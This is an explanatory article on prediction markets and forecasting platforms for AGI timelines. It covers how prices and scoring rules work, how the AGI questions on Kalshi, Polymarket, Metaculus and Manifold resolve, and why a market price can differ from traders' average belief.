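# Prediction markets on AGI timelines: what they measure and how reliable their probabilities are

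## How markets and forecasting platforms produce a probability

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. A contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and people read its price, between $0 and $1, as the probability of the event. Romans were already betting on the choice of the next pope by 1503, and Wall Street had election betting in the 1880s. The University of Iowa opened one of the first electronic prediction markets for the 1988 US presidential election. Wide public use began only around 2022, with the companies Kalshi and Polymarket.

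Forecasting platforms produce probabilities without trading. They ask people for their estimates, combine them, and score everyone once the outcome is known. Metaculus, launched in 2015, works this way. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists a question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive among the platform's most cited. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Both markets and forecasting platforms have questions on when AGI will arrive and who will build it first, and each question defines AGI in its own way.

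### A trade at 15 cents

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. For example, a Yes contract might pay 1 dollar if a company announces AGI before a certain date. If the lowest offer to sell Yes is 15 cents, a trader who buys 100 contracts at that price pays 15 dollars.

Another trader, not the exchange, normally takes the other side of the trade. In a new market, where nobody yet holds contracts to sell, that trader is someone who thinks the announcement is unlikely and buys No at 85 cents. The two payments add up to one dollar, which the exchange holds until the question is settled and one of the traders collects it. Per contract, the Yes buyer risks 15 cents to win 85, and the No buyer risks 85 cents to win 15.

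A price of 15 cents for a contract that pays a dollar can be read as a 15% probability because traders who disagree with it expect to profit by trading. If a trader thinks the chance is 20%, each contract is worth 20 cents to her, so she expects to gain 5 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% also expects to gain 5 cents by buying No, which gives him a 90% chance of a dollar for 85 cents. Only a person who puts the chance at exactly 15% expects no gain from either purchase. People who think the price is too low push it up by buying, and people who think it is too high push it down, until the two pressures balance. The argument is imperfect, partly because it ignores fees and the cost of locking money up for years, but it explains why people treat the price as a forecast.

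The trader also does not have to wait for AGI to make a profit. If the price rises to 25 cents next month, she can sell her contracts and keep the 10 dollars she gained, whatever happens to AI afterwards. A price can therefore reflect what traders expect others to pay soon, as well as how likely they think the event is.

An order book shows the highest price a buyer is offering (the bid) and the lowest price a seller will accept (the ask). The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. When the spread is narrow, such as a bid of 14 cents and an ask of 15, it hardly matters which price is reported as the probability. But if the bid is 6 cents and the ask is 20, a reported probability of 13% may be a midpoint at which nobody has offered to trade, and the last actual trade may be days old.

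Volume and open interest both show how much activity is behind a price. Volume is the number of contracts traded since the market opened, and open interest is the number people still hold. A market can therefore have high volume but very little money still at risk. Suppose one trader buys 100 Yes contracts and another buys the matching No contracts. Volume and open interest are both 100. If the first trader sells her contracts to a newcomer, volume rises to 200 and open interest stays at 100. If the newcomer then sells them to the original No buyer, who wants to exit, his Yes and No contracts cancel out. Volume rises to 300 and open interest falls to zero.

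### Who trades on the exchanges, and who settles the question

Kalshi operates under a federal licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives. In October 2024 it won a court victory over the CFTC that let it relist election contracts, and it then added a much wider range of questions. Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain. It shut out American customers in 2022 after a settlement with the CFTC, and in 2025 it bought a licensed US exchange to readmit them. Outside the US, access depends on local law. Many governments treat prediction markets as gambling, and some ban them.

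Resolution is the decision on a question's outcome, after which contracts pay out. Kalshi files each contract's rules with the CFTC, including which sources count and what must happen for the contract to resolve Yes, and its own staff apply them. Polymarket relies on an outside system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period. After a challenge, holders of UMA's digital token vote, and an outcome needs the support of at least 65% of the tokens pledged for voting.

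Either way, traders are betting on a ruling under written rules. In mid-2025 Polymarket had a question on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would appear in a suit before July. At a NATO summit he wore what many news outlets described as a suit, but the token holders ruled No, citing a lack of consensus in credible reporting. In February 2026 Kalshi had a contract that would pay if Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, left office by the end of the month. He was dead by February 28, but the rules had a special clause for deaths, so Kalshi paid Yes holders the last price before his death rather than the full dollar.

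These disputes also give some idea of how large the exchanges have become. The suit question drew more than $237 million in trading, and the lawsuit over the Khamenei contract concerned positions of about $54 million. But each contract has its own order book, so a question on AGI in 2030 can have almost no orders even on a large exchange.

### Manifold's automatic counterparty

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett started Manifold in December 2021. Its users bet a play-money currency called mana, and any user can open a market on nearly anything, such as whether a particular person will read *War and Peace* this year. Few markets this narrow would ever have a buyer and a seller present at the same time, so Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone at a price set by a formula and computes a new price after each trade.

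Its formula is a variant of one from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. In a simplified version, the program holds a pool of 850 Yes shares and 150 No shares. Its quoted probability of Yes is the No shares' fraction of the pool, 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. Each trade must leave the product of the two holdings unchanged at 127,500. Suppose a user spends 50 mana on Yes. The program turns the mana into 50 Yes and 50 No shares, adds them to the pool, and then gives the user enough Yes shares to bring the product back to 127,500. She receives 262.5 shares at an average price of about 0.19 mana each. The pool now holds 637.5 Yes and 200 No shares, so the new quote is 24%.

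One small bet of 50 mana has moved the "probability" by nine points. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would have moved it by less than one point. Readers of a Manifold number therefore need to know how deep the pool is, much as readers of a Kalshi number need to know the spread.

The economist Robin Hanson devised another formula for such programs, the logarithmic market scoring rule. The price of outcome *i* is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of that expression over all the outcomes, where qᵢ is the number of shares sold on outcome *i* and *b* is a number the operator picks. The larger *b* is, the less each trade moves the prices. The choice of *b* also fixes the operator's largest possible loss in advance. If all prices start equal, that loss is *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, or about 69 dollars for a yes-or-no question with *b* at 100 dollars.

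Under Hanson's rule, a trader who moves the price from 15% to 30% and keeps her shares gains $69 if the event happens and loses $19 if it does not. Each amount is *b* times the change in the logarithm of the market's probability for the actual outcome. In effect, the operator pays her for improving the forecast. Metaculus uses the same kind of scoring without shares.

### Why a scoring rule can reward honesty

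Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly and does not consider itself a prediction market. Anyone can sign up, and nobody stakes money. Users compete for leaderboard places, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. Forecasters could be tempted to exaggerate to look good, so the platform needs a way to discourage this.

Whether forecasters have an incentive to report the probability they believe depends on how the platform scores them. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a scheme that fails, in which a forecaster's score equals the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the true chance is about 17%. A forecaster who reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who believes 17% but reports 5% averages 0.80, so the scheme rewards exaggeration.

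A "proper" scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting exactly what she believes. The Brier score is the simplest example, and scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a page in the manual of a statistics package, gives "quadratic score" as its other name. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.15², or 0.0225, if the event fails, and 0.85², or 0.7225, if it happens. Here is what a person who really believes 15% can expect from various reports:

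| Reported forecast | Score if the event fails | Score if it happens | Expected score, given a belief of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1375 |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| 30% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.1500 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If the belief is *p* and the report is *q*, the expected score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which simplifies to p(1−p) + (q−p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

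Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, but Metaculus uses a different proper scoring rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus says it chose the log score because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%. For example, a forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen gets a log score of −4.6 and a Brier score of 0.980. If she had said 99.9%, her log score would have fallen to −6.9, but her Brier score would have risen only to 0.998. The log score is therefore much better at separating forecasters on AGI questions with a close deadline, where two careful people might disagree over whether the probability is 1% or 5%.

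Metaculus shows users two rescaled versions of the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat guess (50% on a yes-or-no question), and the Peer score compares it with other users' forecasts on the same question. Both are averages over time, so a forecast counts for as long as it remains in place.

Questions of the form "will X happen before year Y", such as "AGI before 2030", need one more safeguard because they can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If scoring stopped at an early landing, a forecaster could raise their expected score by claiming nearly 100% at the start and lowering the figure later. Metaculus therefore assigns scores of zero to the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date. Forecasters who were right early complain that this is unfair,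 but without it the scoring rule would no longer be proper.

### From many forecasts to one number

Newspapers that cite Metaculus quote its community prediction. For a yes-or-no question, this is a median of users' current forecasts that gives newer forecasts more weight. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest to newest. In the version of the formula that forecasters have published, the forecast in position *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so on a question with 100 forecasters, the ten most recent forecasts hold about 43% of the total weight. A small group of users who update soon after news can therefore shift the median quickly, but a single extreme forecast has little effect on it.

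This calculation does not account for forecasters' track records. Metaculus used to compute a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, that weighted users by track record, but retired it in November 2024. Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default and hides the number for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest.

A community prediction can also change when a forecaster withdraws, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% have a median of 60%, which falls to 50% when the middle one withdraws. By default, the site withdraws a forecast that hasn't been updated for 10% of the question's lifetime. That is three days for a one-month question and three years for a thirty-year one, so a community prediction about distant AGI can include forecasts that are years old.

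### Questions that ask for a date

A Metaculus user answers "When will AGI arrive?" with a curve over the possible dates rather than a single probability. The user shapes the curve with sliders and can combine up to five bell-shaped pieces with different weights. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. Metaculus pools the individual curves into a community curve. If a question allows answers beyond the last date on the scale, Metaculus records the probability of those answers separately.

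Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI would be among the best forecasters on the site. When only 14 people had forecast, the community curve implied a 25% chance that this would happen before early February 2026 (the lower quartile), a 50% chance before July 7, 2027 (the median) and a 75% chance before early January 2029 (the upper quartile), with 2.4% of the probability beyond the start of 2034.

Reports usually shorten this forecast to "forecasters expect it in July 2027", which leaves out most of the information. July 2027 is the median, the date by which the group thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is not the most likely date, and half of the probability lies outside the three years between the quartiles.

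A date curve also gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The curve above gives a chance of a little under 75% that the event happens before 2029. Exchanges provide similar information by listing several yes-or-no contracts with different deadlines. If Yes costs 15 cents for "before 2028" and 25 cents for "before 2029", the prices imply a 10% chance that the event happens in 2028. If the two contracts have the same rules apart from the date, Yes should never be cheaper for the later deadline. If it were, anyone could buy the later Yes and the earlier No for less than a dollar, and at least one of them must pay a dollar.

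### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen. The same test works for a market's prices or for the community prediction. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is more demanding because it also improves when forecasts move towards 0 on dry days and towards 1 on wet ones.

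Checking a platform's calibration takes many settled questions. If twenty independent events each have a 15% chance, three will happen on average, but one or none will happen about 18% of the time. A contract priced at 15 cents can pay out even if the price was right. A question on the arrival of AGI settles only once, so people have to check a platform's calibration on other questions, such as elections, interest rates or AI benchmarks, and then judge whether that record carries over to AGI.

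## What the open AGI questions ask

On June 8, 2026, a Kalshi contract on AGI before 2030 cost 71 cents, according to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts. On October 26, the median Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" was November 8, 2030, which puts the chance of its arriving before 2030 below 50%. The traders and forecasters may not disagree, because the Kalshi contract pays if any company announces that it has achieved AGI, while the Metaculus question requires an AI that can, among other things, build a model Ferrari.

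Open AGI questions resolve based on a company's announcement, a list of tests, or someone's judgement of whether a system counts as AGI. Two questions that use the same basis can still have quite different rules.

### Contracts on an announcement

According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI has a one-sentence rule under which it resolves Yes if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline. OpenAI is the only source for the outcome. The rule doesn't define AGI, set a test for it, or specify who can speak for the company and whether a hedged statement counts. The contract could therefore resolve Yes because of a blog post about a model that nobody else considers AGI, or resolve No even though OpenAI had built a system that does every office job but called it something else.

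Polymarket's contract on OpenAI is a little wider. According to the rule reproduced on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, an announcement by "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" counts if it comes by December 31, 2026. The main source is OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting can also settle the question. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page on another tracking site, classifies the contract as having multiple sources and no tie-break. If an executive claimed AGI on a podcast, newspapers reported it as an announcement and OpenAI's press office disowned it, the rule wouldn't determine which source takes precedence, and UMA's token holders would have to decide.

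Kalshi's contract on any company has much longer rules, which close some of these gaps. The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not qualify. The announcement must be official and come after Kalshi opened the market. A private company counts only if at least two of the major business news outlets on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile. Kalshi can verify the outcome from 19 news organisations, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings, or the company itself.

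These rules are strict about the wording of a company's announcement but set no requirements for the system itself, and the claim doesn't have to be credible. A start-up in the news for a funding round could settle the contract by calling its chatbot AGI, so the 71-cent price partly reflects expectations about how companies will advertise. If a university or government laboratory built AGI, the contract would not pay, because neither is a company. The rules also bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, which excludes the lab employees who would know that an announcement was coming.

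The exact wording matters because executives tend to speak loosely about AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as he launched the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". This is a guess about how people will look back, not a statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman did not name a definition or a test, but no announcement contract requires one.

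Here are the most recent dated prices for these contracts, along with an earlier set for the any-company series. The March prices come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which tracks Kalshi's odds.

| Who must announce | Exchange | Date of the prices | Price of Yes, by deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kalshi | Early April 2026 | Before 2027: 15%; before 2028: 26%; before 2030: 44% |
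| OpenAI | Polymarket | June 3, 2026 | Before 2027: 12% |
| Any company | Kalshi | March 28, 2026 | Before April 2028: 51%; before July 2028: 48%; before 2029: 56%; before 2030: 57%; before 2031: 62% |
| Any company | Kalshi | June 8, 2026 | Before 2029: 64%; before 2030: 71%; before 2031: 73% |

All of these prices are from before Brockman's remarks.

### From a ladder of deadlines to yearly odds

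Contracts that differ only in their deadline are sometimes called a ladder. In early April 2026, for example, Kalshi's prices for an OpenAI announcement were 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Subtracting each price from the next gives 11 percentage points for 2027 and 18 for 2028 and 2029 together. The remaining 56% is the implied probability that OpenAI makes no such announcement before 2030.

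The steps of 11 and 18 points are hard to compare directly. The later step covers two years, and less probability remains for it, because OpenAI can only make a first announcement in 2028 if it hasn't already made one. A more useful comparison is the chance of an announcement in each year, given that none has come before.

Kalshi's prices imply an 85% chance that 2027 begins with no announcement and an 11% chance that one comes during that year. The chance of an announcement in 2027, if none has come earlier, is therefore 11/85, or 12.9%. For 2028–29, the same calculation gives 18/74, or 24.3% over two years. If the yearly chance h is the same in both years, then (1 − h)² = 0.757 and h = 13.0%. So the prices fit a steady chance of about 13% a year from 2027 to 2029. If that rate continued, the cumulative chance of an announcement would pass 50% in autumn 2030, although Kalshi's prices stop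 before then.

The first contract doesn't fit so well. In early April, slightly less than nine months of 2026 were left, and a 15% chance over nine months is about 20% a year. Either traders thought OpenAI was more likely to make the announcement soon than later, or the first contract was slightly overpriced.

Yearly figures like these are much less reliable than the prices they come from, because each is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the 15% and the 26% could each be wrong by up to 3 points in either direction, the step for 2027 could be anywhere from 5 to 17 points, and the yearly chance anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

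The any-company prices of June 8 imply a 19% chance of a first announcement in 2029, given none earlier, but only a 7% chance in 2030. It is hard to see why developments in AI would make companies so much less likely to announce in 2030. A mispriced contract at the far end of the ladder seems a better explanation.

In March, two prices on the same ladder were out of order. An announcement before April 2028 was priced at 51%, and one before July 2028 at 48%. A trader who bought the later Yes and the earlier No at those prices would have spent 97 cents and been guaranteed at least a dollar. But she might have had to wait about two years for the payout, a return of roughly 1.5% a year before fees, and she might not have been able to trade at the quoted prices. Mispricing like this can last because traders gain so little from correcting it.

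On Kalshi, any announcement by OpenAI should also settle the any-company contract, apart from the stricter wording, so the any-company price should be at least as high as the OpenAI price. The any-company price was higher, at 57% for before 2030 in late March, compared with 44% for OpenAI about a week later. The difference implies a 13% chance that some other company claims AGI before 2030 and OpenAI does not.

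### How much money is behind the prices

Very few people trade these contracts. In June 2026, Struct counted 504 traders on Polymarket's OpenAI contract and about $78,000 in total volume, an average of $23 per transaction. Its liquidity, roughly the value of the offers waiting in the order book, was $9,139. The 25 latest entries in the list of trades cover about six days and add up to less than $280, and some are two sides of the same trade. In the largest such pair, both traders were exiting, one by selling 118 Yes shares and the other by selling 118 No shares, so open interest fell.

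The spread was still fairly narrow. People who bought Yes that week paid 13 cents, and people who sold it immediately got about 11.5. But so little was on offer that a single order of a few thousand dollars could move the price a long way without any news about AI.

On Kalshi, some of the any-company contracts had only about $1,000 to $4,000 of open interest in April 2026. Traders do bet large sums on AI questions that resolve soon. Struct's page also lists a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026, which had $1.82 million of volume, about 23 times as much as the AGI contract.

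In October, Metaculus had about 1,800 forecasters on its question about "weakly general AI" and about 1,900 on its question about the "first general AI system".

### Metaculus' tests for "weakly general AI"

Both of these Metaculus questions list tests. An earlier wording of the weaker one, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, calls for a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

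- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person, of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
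- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours' worth of play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. Metaculus added this requirement so that four specialised programs joined together would not qualify.

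In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. According to the summary of his post in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), GPT-4.5 had passed the equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 had passed the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

That count is probably fair to the question's intent, but a strict reader of the rules could object to parts of it. The three passes come from three different models, while the question requires one. GPT-3 is a doubtful example because OpenAI's 2020 paper reported a score of about 78% on Winogrande, the set of schemas that Metaculus suggests. The limit of ten SAT exams is hard to apply to any model trained on a large part of the web, because its developers may not know how many exams the training data included.

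The evidence on the Turing test is better. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, but the Loebner requirement was not meant to be the hardest kind of Turing test.

The Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, was hard for AI in 2020 because its rewards are rare, and a player has to cross rooms full of traps and fetch keys to earn them. Programs built for Atari games have got through it, but they needed far more than 100 hours of practice and could not also discuss an SAT problem. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, suggest that a general model could now do it. Live Science reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9%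 with software suited to OpenAI's models. The benchmark does not test *Montezuma's Revenge*, though, and Metaculus still had the question open on October 26.

The question can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he picks decide by majority vote. So an announcement can settle even a question about capability, although here the company must credibly claim that its system meets the listed criteria.

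The question resolves to the date when the qualifying system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judgement comes later. In the October forecast, the median was September 3, 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. A quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think an existing model will later be judged to qualify, and others may have forgotten to update their forecasts.

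### The "first general AI system" and its Ferrari

Metaculus' stronger question requires much more. A single unified system again has to meet all four criteria, which Manifold's play-money copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, repeats in full.

| Test | What counts as a pass | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Two hours with text, images and audio, and judges who are trying to expose the machine; one success is enough | The five-minute result for GPT-4.5 does not carry over |
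| Robotics | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | Probably the hardest of the four |
| Knowledge | At least 75% on every task and 90% on average in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU | GPT-4o averaged 88.7% in 2024, and later models are stronger |
| Programming | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with one attempt at each | Developers rarely report APPS scores for new models |

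Language models have improved very quickly at the kinds of tasks in the knowledge and programming tests, and would probably have passed both by now if developers still cared about APPS. But to assemble the model car, a robot has to pick up small parts, line them up and notice when something has gone wrong, and being excellent at writing code helps only to a limited extent with that. The question may therefore stay open for years after AI can do most desk work.

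It can also resolve in three ways: by a demonstration of all four abilities, by a credible statement from the developers, or by a majority vote of the author and two experts. The vote here does not require a dispute, so the committee could in principle decide that a system qualifies before anyone has tested whether it can assemble a model kit.

In October the middle half of the community's probability ran from March 26, 2028 to October 2036, with a median of November 2030. An undated reading of Manifold's copy, which had only 23 traders, gave an expected year of 2036.4. Two groups with exactly the same beliefs could produce both numbers, despite the gap of more than five years, because Manifold's figure is a mean. The scale runs to 2100, and a small probability of very late dates moves a mean much more than a median.

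A more basic objection to both Metaculus questions is that their tests are short. An AI could pass every one of them and still be unable to run a project for a month, and many people would not call such a system AGI. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, addresses this objection. It will resolve No if its creator feels comfortable applying the word AGI to the system that settles the Metaculus question. The price in April 2026 was 76%, meaning traders thought he probably would not. Only seven people had traded, so the price is weak evidence.

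It is also unclear whether forecasters are answering the question as written. Metaculus separately asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in October the median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. Counting from the median date for weak AGI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the "first general AI system". These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because medians from different groups do not have to add up and a superintelligent AI could exist without having assembled a model car, which the general AI question requires. But some forecasters probably have their own idea of AGI in mind and pay little attention to that requirement.

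### Manifold: a dictionary definition and a Turing test

Manifold has a long series of markets, one for each year, with titles such as "Will we get AGI before 2027?" They all define AGI as a system that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", which includes reasoning, planning, learning quickly and learning from experience. A market resolves Yes if someone creates such a system and publicly announces it before the deadline.

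In 2025 the series' creator deleted their account, leaving traders to work out what the definition meant. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader proposed settling the whole series by another Manifold market, which depends on a demanding Turing test. He disclosed that he was betting heavily on No. Others replied that this would drop the requirement to learn from experience, which they considered the best part of the original definition. Someone suggested the standard of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can join calls, send emails, write code and use any website at least as well as a person. Another trader answered that this standard was also too weak, because an AI could do such a job without learning quickly. A few wanted to cancel the markets and start again, but others objected that this would take back profits people had already made.

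The traders had bought shares in a market whose definition of AGI everybody could agree with as long as AGI was far away, but they disagreed when they had to say what would count. The price of a loosely worded market therefore partly reflects traders' guesses about who will make the final decision and how strict they will be.

In April 2025 the prices were 5% for AGI before 2026, 19% before 2027, 34% before 2028, 52% before 2029 and 65% before 2030. For later deadlines they rose slowly, to 80% before 2040 and 90% before 2048. These prices had some of the same flaws as Kalshi's. They implied a 13% chance of AGI arriving in 2029 and a 1% chance in 2030, and AGI before 2039 was priced lower than AGI before 2038.

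The Turing-test market from that argument, "AGI When?", supplies the date for a countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. It resolves to the year in which there is an AI that could pass a high-quality adversarial test. It refers to a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett for the details, and to a bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur. The judges talk by text with computers and people, and everyone involved tries to help the judges identify the machine. In Barnett's version, an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the real people. If the test includes five people, the AI only has to seem more human than one of them to half the judges.

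Traders in the comments disagreed about how much such a test would prove. The argument for it is that a long conversation with a hostile expert can cover almost anything, so an AI that passes must be able to do a lot. One objection was that judges would use trick questions aimed at language models' known weaknesses, which many real people would fail too. Another was that the big labs train their models not to deceive people, so the first AGI might be bad at pretending to be human and the market would resolve a year or two late. A third trader worried that nobody would bother to run the test even if an AI was obviously smart enough. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test might also not be run for that reason.

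### Who gets there first

Questions about who will reach AGI first have additional rules. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* resolves to the organisation that achieves AGI and is the first to reveal it, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. A lab that achieves AGI in secret can therefore lose to one that achieves it later but reveals it first. Under the market's rules, if Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic led the research, Anthropic would win even if Meta supplied the money and the computers. If Google and Stanford worked together with no clear leader, Google would win because it comes first in the market's order of precedence.

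Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), with 61 forecasters, put Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 34.6%, OpenAI at 21.2% and Anthropic at 18.2%, leaving 26% for everyone else. The Information found that Google DeepMind was also the favourite in two Manifold markets. In October 2026, Metaculus gave an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a group within a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would come from a government project.

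It is easy to misread a price on a winner when the question has a deadline, because nobody may win. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on each lab being the first to build AGI before 2030, and the contract on Lab A costs 20 cents. If all the contracts pay nothing when the deadline passes without AGI, then

price of Lab A = P(AGI before 2030) × P(Lab A is first, given AGI before 2030).

If a contract that pays $1 if Lab A builds AGI first, before 2030, trades at 20 cents, a trader who accepts that price and puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at 40% must think Lab A has a 50% chance of being first if AGI arrives by then. Reading the 20 cents as a one in five chance that Lab A wins the race would badly underrate the lab.

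Now suppose that the exchange refunds everyone if nobody wins. A trader then gains and loses nothing, so the chance of AGI before 2030 no longer affects the price. With the same beliefs as before, the trader would now pay up to 50 cents for Lab A. Before comparing the odds of two labs on different sites, a reader has to check what each site does if nobody wins by the deadline, and whether "nobody" is one of the options.

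The deadline also affects which companies look likely to build AGI. If AGI arrives before 2030, one of today's leading labs will almost certainly have built it. Metaculus' question closes at the end of 2075, which leaves time for companies that do not exist yet to build it.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays if OpenAI announces AGI before the deadline, even if other companies have already done so. It therefore doesn't measure which company will be first, although people sometimes quote it that way.

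### One system, different answers

The differences between the rules are easiest to see by imagining a system and checking how each question would treat it.

| Imagined case | Kalshi, any company | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, first general AI system | Manifold, yearly series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up known to the business press officially declares its chatbot AGI, and experts laugh | Yes | No | No | No |
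| An AI can do any remote job as well as a person, but its maker avoids the word AGI and it cannot control a robot | No | Only after a demonstration or a credible claim | No | Probably yes |
| An AI passes the four weaker tests but loses the thread of any task longer than a day | No | Yes | No | Probably no |
| A government laboratory shows the world a system that passes every test and can do all intellectual work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
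| A company has the same system and keeps it secret | No | No | No | No |

The remote worker is the most important of these cases because such a system could change the economy while the Kalshi contract and Metaculus' stronger question both stayed open. Its maker might avoid calling it AGI because the claim could bring regulators or lawsuits, or affect contracts with business partners. Another company with a weaker system might claim AGI as soon as it could to help close a funding round.

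Traders can profit when the prices in a ladder are out of order, but no such trade links the Kalshi price to the Metaculus date. Someone who expects companies to claim AGI early and robots to improve slowly can, without contradiction, buy Yes on Kalshi at 71 cents and forecast a date in the 2040s for the Ferrari task on Metaculus.

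## Why a price can differ from a probability

Traders who disagree with a price push it towards what they believe, so it ends up somewhere among their beliefs, but this argument doesn't determine where. It also assumes that traders collect their winnings soon and value a dollar equally whether or not the event happens. Both assumptions are doubtful for AGI. A contract can tie up money for years, and AGI might make the money much less useful or leave nobody alive to collect it.

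### Manski's bounds

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) worked out what the price would be if traders disagree and each has a fixed budget. He assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected gain, so they bet their whole budget on whichever side looks better, even if the advantage is tiny. He also assumes that no single trader can move the price and that traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs.

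Call the price of Yes *p* and a trader's belief *q*. With a budget of $100, a trader whose *q* is above *p* buys 100/p Yes contracts, and a trader whose *q* is below *p* buys 100/(1−p) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the two totals must be equal:

(share of traders with q above p) / p = (share of traders with q below p) / (1 − p).

The two shares add up to 1, so the equation holds only if the share of traders with beliefs above *p* equals *p*. At a price of 15 cents, 15% of traders think the chance is higher than 15%, and 85% think it is lower. The few Yes buyers can balance the many No buyers because $100 buys 667 Yes contracts but only 118 No contracts.

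Many sets of beliefs fit a price of 15 cents. The average belief is highest, at nearly 28%, if 85% of traders put the probability just under 15% and the rest are certain that the event will happen. It is lowest, at about 2%, if 85% think the event is impossible and the rest put the probability just over 15%. In general, the average lies between p² and 2p − p², where p is the price in dollars. If traders behaved as Manski assumes, Kalshi's 71-cent price for an AGI announcement before 2030 would imply only that their average belief was between 50% and 92%.

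These limits come from extreme cases, but the price can also mislead in ordinary ones. Suppose traders' beliefs range from 0% to 20%, with 10% the most common and the number of traders falling off evenly on either side. The average belief is 10%, but under Manski's rule the price is 14.6 cents. A similar group centred on 90% would produce a price of 85.4 cents. The price therefore overstates the traders' average belief for unlikely events and understates it for likely ones. This pattern is called the favourite-longshot bias, after the racetrack, where horses at long odds tend to win less often than their prices imply. Manski notes that an earlier study of betting on two-horse races had reached the same equation and offered it as an explanation for the bias.

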